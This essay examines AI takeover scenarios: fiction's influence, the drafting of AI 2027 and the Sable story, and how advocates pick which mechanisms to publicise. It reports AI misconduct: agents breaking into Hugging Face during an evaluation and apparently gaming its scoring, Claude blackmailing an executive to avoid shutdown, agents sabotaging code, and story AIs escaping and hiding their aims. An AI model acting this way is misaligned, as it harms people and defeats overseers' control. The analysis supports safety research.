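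These accounts show that fiction drew people to the subject and gave them some of their concepts, but not that it gave anyone a plot. The only evidence that Sable's escape or the bioweapon in *AI 2027* was borrowed from films is similarity. Familiarity with films can also lead authors to avoid their plots, as when Christiano set out to describe a failure unlike the stereotype.

### Lee's comparison with Hollywood

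In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 essay in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that these predictions simplify events as films do, though he thinks it silly to dismiss a prediction because it sounds like science fiction. In *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing and about six colleagues build a codebreaking machine, and an idea in a bar lets them break the German codes within minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and their methods took months to refine.

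Lee first objected to the idea of a decisive moment when an AI starts improving itself and quickly surpasses humans. He pointed out that AI companies were already using their models to build the next ones. Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models described more than 30 such uses, yet it credited 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. He expected AI to take over more of the work each year without any clear turning point.

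Some work published in 2026 fits this description. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. They had Claude write the training scenarios and draft and revise the answers, while people chose what to try. But a gradual handover can still end abruptly. One of Lee's readers replied that self-improvement dominates only after the last human bottlenecks have gone. If machines did their share instantly and people still did a tenth of the original work, the whole job would go ten times faster, or a hundred times faster if people did only a hundredth. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so smooth progress up to that point can't rule out an abrupt ending.

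Lee's second objection is to the idea of a unique superbeing. Companies run many copies of a model for different customers, and Lee argued that people could use their own AI to defend themselves against a rogue one, much as a chess player with a strong program can hold out against another program. He was right about the many copies, but they don't always stay separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. This weakens the assumption that copies will act independently, though one incident doesn't refute the idea of defensive AI.

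The third objection, to machines with human personalities and ambitions, has held up only in part. Lee noted that the software in Waymo's self-driving cars resets after every ride and ChatGPT after every conversation. He thought human users would keep making the important decisions. He wrote that a science chatbot might suggest hacking into a data centre to finish an experiment sooner, but nobody would have a reason to give it the power to do so. Two years later, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI essentially left its models unattended for days and they broke into another company. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures by frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

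Lee's premise that AI would have little autonomy no longer holds. His doubt that AI would have human motives is better supported, because neither explanation of the agents' behavior requires greed or a lust for power. Platformer attributes the break-in to training that rewards achieving objectives, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Lee's charge also fits some scenarios much better than others. He acknowledged that writers such as Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks imagine billions of AI systems gradually gaining wealth and power, with no sudden jump and no single winner. Only his third objection applies to their scenarios.

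### Stories as training data

Language models learn from these stories, a complication Čapek never faced. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, it learns to play whatever character the text suggests, and developers then train it to stay in the role of a helpful assistant. It can still slip out of that role, as in February 2024, when users found that Microsoft's chatbot would demand worship and threaten them with torture if they addressed it as "SupremacyAGI".

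Gwern's Clippy reads about a treacherous AI and begins to imitate it. In May 2026, Anthropic suggested that something similar had happened to Claude. In tests in 2025, Claude faced a fictional company that planned to shut it down, and found emails revealing an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic attributed this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported it as a claim about fiction, but internet text also includes news, forum arguments and research papers.

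Kutasov and colleagues mention science fiction as the most likely source. They think Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

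They then trained models on invented stories, unrelated to blackmail, about AIs that behave well. Combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Training on a much smaller amount of text, made up of examples of Claude giving users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour on a set of three tests from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

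These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that other stories caused the original problem, just as a drug can relieve a headache without showing what caused it. A more direct test would change what a model reads about AI from the start of training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small models. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, some derived from *AI 2027*. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

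| Training text | Situations like those in the invented documents | New situations | First set, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Filtering helped, which supports Anthropic's general idea. But documents about bad behaviour made little difference, and none in new situations. After assistant training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the ordinary one. The same kind of document did lasting harm when Tice and colleagues added it only near the end of pretraining, so the order of training mattered. A model choosing at random would score 50 percent, so the ordinary model's 45 percent doesn't show a strong tendency to behave badly.

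The experiment also provides little evidence about fiction in particular. The filter removed factual discussion of AI along with fictional characters such as HAL, and the invented documents included research papers and news articles as well as film plots. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction by itself, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that much of a novel's text is scenery and plot, and that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions.

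### Doubts about the loop

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, named for the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about, accepts that models imitate characters but offers two other explanations for the blackmail. Claude may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as a disgruntled employee, in a test that made the compromising emails very easy to find. Or its later training may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many positive stories could have suppressed the behaviour. A commenter replied that the experiments still make pretraining a plausible source, even if they don't show that stories about AI in particular are responsible.

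In Anthropic's original study, *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. This is a further difficulty for the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a drama, since such a model might have done the opposite, although believing in the situation could also be part of the role.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had answered the general worry before Anthropic made its claim. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, normally behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. The group also discusses an experiment in which documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more, but further training aimed at its behaviour largely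 removed the effect. The group expects training on difficult tasks to matter increasingly, and to give models a drive to succeed that leads them to treat rules as obstacles.

This reply is good for situations that the later training covers, but weaker for unfamiliar ones, where Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on text from its earlier training. An opportunity to seize power would also be unfamiliar, since developers can only simulate it.

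Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) proposes that these stories reveal more about people than about language models. If models learn even partly from the stories, it is hard to separate what they reveal about people from what they reveal about models, which affects how much a test can confirm. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, has noticed that many observed AI failures closely match ones already described online. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he gives three possible reasons: the writers were right, researchers look only for what they expect, or the writing caused the failures. He considers the third "pretty hypothetical", though probably real. At least one fairly clear case of it exists, though it involves research rather than fiction. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 4 sometimes adopted the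 persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments, and that it had to train this out.

A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article took the first view, arguing that fictional AIs resist being switched off because doing so makes sense for anything with a goal, and that real ones may resist for the same reason. On this view, the familiar plot and the real failure would have the same cause, and neither would need to have produced the other.

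### Calls for different stories

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Anthropic's claim by writing on Marginal Revolution that a positive world view had never been more valuable to society. Others want to supply positive stories. Transformer reports a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house", and a team called Hyperstition provided hundreds of thousands of stories for some of Tice and colleagues' experiments.

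Even if frightening AI stories influence models, it doesn't follow that people should stop writing them. The AI Futures Project regards its scenarios as a tiny share of the text that models are trained on, and thinks companies could leave such material out if it proved harmful. Companies could also label stories as good or bad examples. The critic of Anthropic's claim says that if a company trained a dangerous AI on Terminator stories, the company would be responsible, not the people who wrote them. He would remove the most psychotic fictional AIs from the training data but keep explanations of why an AI might seek power, partly because a model could infer those from history.

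In many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues, the AI considers doing something harmful, sees what it would gain, and decides against it. Stories like these may be more useful replacements for takeover stories than cheerful ones.

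## How scenarios are drafted, rewritten and retold

Several people have described how they wrote their takeover scenarios. Their accounts are better evidence of why they chose a plot than its resemblance to a film or an apocalypse, though people can misremember their reasons or not know them.

### Writing one year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most stories are "written backwards". The author chooses the ending and then arranges events to reach it, whereas real events happen in order and aren't arranged to please an audience. He instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He often had to settle for an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one.

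This method avoids a chosen ending but has a bias of its own. An author who always picks the most likely next year will leave out anything that is unlikely in any single year, even if it will probably happen at some point. Suppose the chance of a failed takeover attempt is 20 percent each year. The author would leave it out every time, but the chance of five years without one is only

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

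The story would then omit something with a two-in-three chance of happening. This might be one reason failed attempts are so rare in takeover stories, and it could apply even to writers who have no taste for suspense and don't find such attempts far-fetched. A writer can add a surprise on purpose, but then has to choose which one.

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* without a decisive ending, which is rare for a forecast. In a later note, he explained that AI does take over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He had stopped writing because he found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to publish the rest first.

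The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write a scenario that gave the size of the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion. He said he didn't know how to write a consistent one for "anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". This is unusually direct evidence that slow scenarios are harder to write. They may be harder because the writer has to work out how governments, companies and voters would react over many years, or because slow takeovers don't make sense.

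The essay has a good record so far. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists only a few errors. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, and the essay had predicted 2025. The predicted wave of AI propaganda had not arrived. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he was not a neutral judge. The record also provides little evidence about takeover, because the essay ends before the year in which Kokotajlo expected one.

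### The making of *AI 2027*

In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo described how his team wrote *AI 2027*. He and the forecaster Eli Lifland worked on it alone for a couple of months before others joined. They again wrote forwards, one period at a time. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole draft and started over.

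When the team got to the stranger parts of 2027, they paused to run war games, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario, but in the end only borrowed ideas. In one game, somebody suggested having the AIs build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then prove that they weren't cheating on a treaty. The president also used it to test the loyalty of the people around him, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

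However, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the games all start in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Each lasts four hours, and most end with superintelligence. Players can't discover a takeover that takes thirty years, because the setup rules it out. Within that setup, the AI follows human intentions in some games, governments hand power to the leading company in some, and a few end in a world war.

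In December 2024, the team wrote the draft that became *AI 2027*, and more than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month. Parts of the story also changed because of real events. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law. The actual bill didn't, and the published version has almost no regulation.

While the team was working, lead author Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028. Alexander says they kept 2027 in the story because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members expected slower progress, and Alexander suggested treating the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and the chance of being right. Detail also makes a story harder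 to revise, since moving the intelligence explosion by a year means reworking everything that depends on it. But a year is a small change, and the story would count as a fast takeover with either date.

Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The project's website says that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Kokotajlo maintains that the rewriting didn't change the events, and that they are still the team's best guess. Alexander also says he can't take credit for the forecast.

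Someone could check this by listing the events in the December draft and the published version, then comparing the speed of the takeover, the number of systems and how much the AI hides. Alexander would not have made all the changes, because the team was also revising the story in response to comments during those months. Intermediate drafts or an editing history could separate his changes from the team's. The people who commented in December could also help, since they read the story before most of the rewriting.

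Even if every event survived the rewrite, the emphasis might have changed. Suppose the draft gave a congressional hearing and an AI's secret sabotage one paragraph each, and the final version gave the hearing a sentence and the sabotage a page. Both versions would have the same list of events, but readers of the final one would probably remember a story about sabotage. Counting the words spent on each event would reveal the change in emphasis.

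The team wrote the hopeful ending backwards, by the standard Kokotajlo set in 2021. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that it was harder to write than the first ending because they had to get to a good outcome from a difficult situation. They had no such target for the first ending, so its familiar kind of takeover is better evidence for the plausibility explanation.

An ending reached by writing forwards is still limited evidence. Kokotajlo's abandoned draft from 2021 had already ended in takeover, and when the team started *AI 2027* again, they knew how the first attempt had turned out. Writing forwards keeps authors from choosing an ending for effect, but their existing beliefs still influence the story, so authors who expect a takeover can write in good faith and still arrive at one.

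### Pacing Sable for readers

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story of Sable to tie together the arguments in the first part of their book. They explain on the If Anyone Builds It website that some people find a danger more real when they imagine one particular path to it.

The two also considered a much shorter path, described in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*. Sable's developer, Galvanic, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent almost at once, which they consider "entirely plausible", and the story would have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. They decided against this because it would have felt less plausible to readers. Of the scenarios they found plausible, they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario".

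Writing for readers made this takeover slower. It also made it more like a heist, because the short version would have left out much of the secret preparation, including the hired helpers and the sabotage. The wish to please readers can't explain why this takeover is fast, since the authors would have accepted a faster one.

Their account also shows how writers who aim for plausibility can leave out things that really happen. They imagine a headline in which Galvanic launches a pornographic anime companion and wins a Department of Defense contract while its best chatbot is still calling itself Adolf Hitler. They say readers would not have believed it, but it happened with xAI and its chatbot Grok. Readers might also not believe a story in which people knowingly keep using a misaligned AI for ten years, however likely it is.

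Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but they didn't have the time or space. According to the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a longer book would have explored several scenarios.

### From book to video

AI in Context, which makes videos about AI, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. In AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling, the makers list eight changes and give two main reasons, simplicity and similarity to current AI systems. These are six of the eight:

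| Feature | Book | Video | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One mind spread across 200,000 processors | Many separate copies | Both |
| Reasoning | Mostly in long lists of numbers | In text, like current models | Both |
| Influence on its own training | Repeats certain thoughts so that training will reinforce them | Retrains itself directly | Both |
| Amount of thinking | Over a trillion steps in 16 hours | Less | Similarity |
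| Memory | Long-term, fairly human | No such memory | Simplicity |
| Other versions | Tampers with the smaller commercial model and builds a specialist in biomedicine | Left out | Simplicity |

The video's largest change is to replace one mind with many copies, which affects two of the variables Clarke and Martin used to compare scenarios, the similarity of the systems and their coordination. The video also drops the new technique that made the book's Sable so capable, because its makers wanted to show that a dangerous scenario doesn't necessarily require a breakthrough. They didn't think the book was unrealistic.

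All eight changes leave Sable without a serious rival, its aims secret and people unable to regain control. A retelling naturally keeps these parts of the plot, so their presence is little evidence of how likely they are. But the changes remove some of the story's reasons for them. For example, without the new technique, Sable is only a larger version of current models, and competitors may have something similar a few months later.

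Sable's secrecy is also harder to explain in the video. In the book, Sable mostly thinks in a form that people can't read, and it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. The video's Sable reasons in text, like Safer-1 in *AI 2027*. It could still hide its plans if nobody read the text carefully or if the text didn't reflect its real reasoning, but then the story depends on a different human failure. Each change may make the AI more realistic but the unchanged plot less so.

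### Attempts to widen the range

Some groups have tried to get other kinds of story written. AI Impacts set up the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) to produce concrete examples across the range of plausible scenarios, partly "to decrease bias in thinking about the future". Participants wrote a short history of the future, asked others to criticise its realism, and revised it until the criticism died down. By October 2021, the project had run two small workshops.

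Kokotajlo helped organise a scenario-writing workshop and wrote *What 2026 looks like* for it. He remembers that some participants wrote dated timelines like his, while others wrote scenes from ordinary life, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. One unusual response to AI Impacts' invitation describes AI producing ideologies so persuasive that research collapses and society stagnates for years. No AI takes over, and people eventually recover.

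The project had no systematic way of choosing scenarios, according to its own description. The organisers told beginners about a "random future generator", which might have led them to unfamiliar scenarios, but nobody had to use it. Asking for criticism of a story's realism could also work against the aim of reducing bias. If all the critics expect a fast takeover, they will have more objections to a story about a slow one, and its author may revise it until it resembles the other stories.

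When *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Its examples of good enough work included Clymer's story, one of many about a fast, secret takeover by one system. Kokotajlo said the project's scenario contest drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. He marked both down for plausibility, so he was not simply rewarding the standard escape plot. Other entries skipped long periods or left important questions unanswered.

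The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, chose the two futures in its AI Pathways project because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. One relies on powerful AI tools with little agency, and the other on decentralised development that favours defensive technology, an approach known as d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a report on each, with interviews and comments from 26 others. Both reports describe ways to get the benefits of AI more safely, so they add to the range of AI futures but not to the number of takeover stories, few of which involve a narrow system.

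The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) came closest to covering the full range of possibilities. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI automates much of AI research and whether anyone finds a reliable way to align very capable systems. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten stories. It describes four rules for discarding sets, which would leave 210 if applied strictly.

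Two of the rules would each remove 128 sets. One excludes futures in which nobody has solved alignment and AI has not automated research. CFG reasoned that AI would be less likely to become highly capable in these futures, so misalignment would matter less. But this rule also excludes a slow takeover by systems that human engineers gradually improve. The other rule excludes futures with powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the list had to stay short. The first rule fits the plausibility explanation and the second fits the selection explanation, but a reader who saw only the ten stories could not tell which explanation applied to which omission.

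CFG also used its advisers to add possibilities. Its researchers had assumed that an arms race over AI would lead to open conflict. Experts suggested that countries might instead stay divided for a long time without a war, and CFG wrote both endings. In another of its stories, about loss of control, AI systems try to consolidate their power in 2031 and 2032. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 advisers, so CFG's scenarios are not independent of *AI 2027*.

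None of these projects gave writers a combination of takeover variables that no scenario had used and asked them to write a plausible story around it, so the remaining gaps are only weak evidence that such stories can't be written. It is easier to document that few scenarios get finished. Kokotajlo thinks many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy to write about it, and that others avoid making predictions that critics could later hold against them. He especially wanted optimists to explain in detail how things would go well.

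People can write a rough scenario quickly. In exercises that Kokotajlo helped run, participants had three hours to write one, and the organisers then taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast events moved. The organisers could not publish the scenarios because of confidentiality rules. Turning a rough draft into something that outsiders will read and argue about takes much longer. *What 2026 looks like* took Kokotajlo roughly two months of half-time work, and he estimated that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year.

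## How advocacy goals select the mechanisms that get publicized

Groups that want to change laws or public opinion choose which AI takeover scenarios to promote, and they may talk about only one or two of the several they think possible. Suppose a group's staff put the chance of takeover at 2 percent through cyberattacks, 2 percent through an engineered disease and 6 percent through slow dependence on AI. If they publicize only the first two, because officials understand them, everything they say can be true. But people who judge a danger by how often they hear about it will overlook the route the staff consider most likely.

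At least five rules could determine which mechanisms advocates publicize. Advocates can pick the one that rests on the fewest claims a sceptic would dispute, the one that officials already deal with, the one that supports the remedy they want, or the one that did best in tests with the public. They can also leave out whatever might help an attacker.

### Asking sceptics to accept less

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explained why he usually chose nanotechnology to show how a superintelligence could kill everyone. Researchers had already worked out in some detail the minimum that nanomachines could do, so he could present the story as a lower bound. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins. A real superintelligence might do something cleverer, but a reader who accepts this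 route doesn't need to accept any other.

AI in Context followed the same rule when it left the book's technical breakthrough out of its Sable video. Yudkowsky's example suits people who accept that superintelligence is possible but doubt that it could do much in the physical world, while the video suits people who doubt the sudden leap in ability. Which story requires the fewest new assumptions therefore depends on what the audience already believes, and the story that is hardest to reject is not necessarily the most likely.

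### What officials already handle

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have departments and treaties for those two risks, but nothing comparable for a gradual loss of influence to AI systems.

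The statement doesn't name a mechanism, and the signatories may only have wanted a comparison of the right scale. CFG's scenario project is a clearer case because its researchers said they dropped one group of futures for being less relevant to policy, not for being unlikely.

A lobbyist could use AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) to see which concerns each party's voters already have. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online in June 2026. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 percent to 61), national-security testing of the most capable models (65 to 56) and cybersecurity rules for developers (71 to 65). Anyone lobbying Republican politicians therefore has a reason to talk about China and hackers.

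The same message may do less well with the general public. National-security testing had 59 percent support, the lowest of eight questions about federal oversight, while 78 percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The comparison is rough, because people could support or oppose the testing but had to choose between two policies in the question about standards. The poll also covered policies, not how a catastrophe might happen, so it doesn't directly show which stories voters find convincing.

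### Stories that lead to a remedy

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is unusually open about working towards a remedy. In July and August 2026, the research firm tested messages about AI on groups of liberal and conservative men and women. It planned to begin with problems that already worried them, such as jobs and harm to children, then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks", and finally turn to regulation.

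The policies at the end included government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, and more local control over data centres. The possibility that an AI could escape its developer is a good argument for the first three, but not for local control over data centres. Participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the frightening part of the message wasn't needed to win that support.

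Different remedies suit different dangers. Audits make most sense if an inspector could find the fault in one company's model, export controls if a foreign rival is short of chips, and a pause if nobody yet knows how to detect or fix the problem. Gradual disempowerment is awkward for campaigners because people could keep losing influence even if every system passed its audit. This could help explain why fewer groups publicise it, though this explanation is inferred from the remedies, and campaigners have not said so themselves.

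A match between a story and a remedy doesn't show which came first. Someone who believes that any superintelligence would kill everyone has good reason to demand a halt, and needn't have invented the danger to justify it. Engagious provides better evidence of which came first, because it changed its argument between rounds while continuing to promote specific policies.

### Messages that test well

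The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, has compared takeover with other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a survey of 1,063 Americans that October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four at a time and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

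Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and use the resulting political pressure to get rules that also reduce larger risks. If campaigners follow this advice, the public will hear fewer takeover stories, even if no one has found them less plausible.

The test ranked messages against one another, so the last-placed theme could still have moved some people. Wording also mattered. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average score of the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. The result for existential risk depends on only three messages. And the survey recorded what people said would make them act, which may differ from what actually would.

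Still, believing that AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't seem to make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

Engagious also chose between claims by how well they scored. It first tried the claim that AI was making people dumber. Users didn't think this was happening to them, so Engagious switched to the claim that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. Its summary gives no evidence that the second claim is truer than the first.

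Groups that focus on present harms test their messages too. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used survey experiments, focus groups and interviews to compare explanations, metaphors and values. It advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. A story in which nobody can stop the AI would go against that advice, even if it were probable.

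The wording of the alternatives can matter as much as the message. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was allowing them with safety rules, so a campaigner could truthfully report either number.

A longer explanation may persuade people that a slogan would not. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose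 from about 50 to 70 percent.

That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer as before. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares was reporting on his own talk.

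### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics often say that takeover stories distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

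The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce ratings of its ability to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

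*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim is simply not true. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, but critics also worry about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. A minister who has one afternoon for AI may have to choose between meetings on the two dangers, even if both worry her more than before. Gilardi himself said, in a comment published by the University of Zurich, that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

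### Details left out for safety

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could do harm if it spread. In the best-documented attempt to withhold such information, an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* in 2011 to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them.

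A writer who knows a workable way for an AI to build a weapon has the same reason for caution. The story might then say only that the AI releases a disease, and readers can't tell whether the writer responsibly left out the method or never had one, which would be a gap in the argument. The writer could show the full version privately to specialists and publish their verdict, but readers would still have to trust the specialists.

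This caution can affect both which mechanisms people hear about and how much detail they get. Authors can safely explain gradual disempowerment at length because doing so doesn't give instructions for causing harm. Engineered diseases are nonetheless prominent in the best-known stories, whereas published accounts would favour slow failures if safety were the main concern. This suggests that other influences are stronger, or that authors think a single vague sentence about a disease is safe enough.

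### Advocacy films

Campaigners sometimes dramatise a mechanism in a film. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots* (2017) to coincide with a United Nations meeting on weapons. In the film, a company demonstrates palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire an explosive charge at it. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and students. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the drones combine technologies that already exist, and calls for a ban on such weapons.

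*Slaughterbots* isn't about AI takeover, because people choose the targets. The film shows a particular kind of weapon, which suits its call for a ban because diplomats already negotiate bans on particular weapons. A film about humans losing control of the economy would give diplomats less to put in a treaty.

*Writing Doom* (2024), which won a competition run by the same institute, is about the difficulty of choosing a mechanism. The writers of a television series have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. They realize it could be dangerous without hating people, and that humans would have little chance against it, which would make a poor contest. The film can discuss several ideas and objections because it shows people arguing about a takeover instead of the takeover itself.

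Supporters of such films point to earlier successes. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, but think it worked partly because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe. *Effective AI Outreach* includes *Dr. Strangelove* among the cultural pressures behind treaties such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the film came out in January 1964, after countries had signed that treaty in August 1963.

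Choosing who appears in a film also affects the story. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticises a documentary for giving equal weight to the views of Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Safety groups are also recruiting people who already have an audience. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who made videos about romance novels, climate change and technology tips learned how to warn viewers about rogue AI.

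### A halt, a review and a refusal

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared statements from three sources with different aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants faster technological progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harm to marginalised communities.

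OpenAI's remarks about the Hugging Face attack are the summer's clearest statements of a developer's view. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack "a significant security incident". In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson called it unprecedented and promised a review.

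| Who | Danger stressed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A superintelligence with the wrong goals disempowers and kills everyone | International limits, or a halt |
| OpenAI, on the attack | Models break into another company during a test | A review with outside advisers, then a public report |
| Andreessen | Stagnation, fear and too much regulation | Freer markets and more technology |
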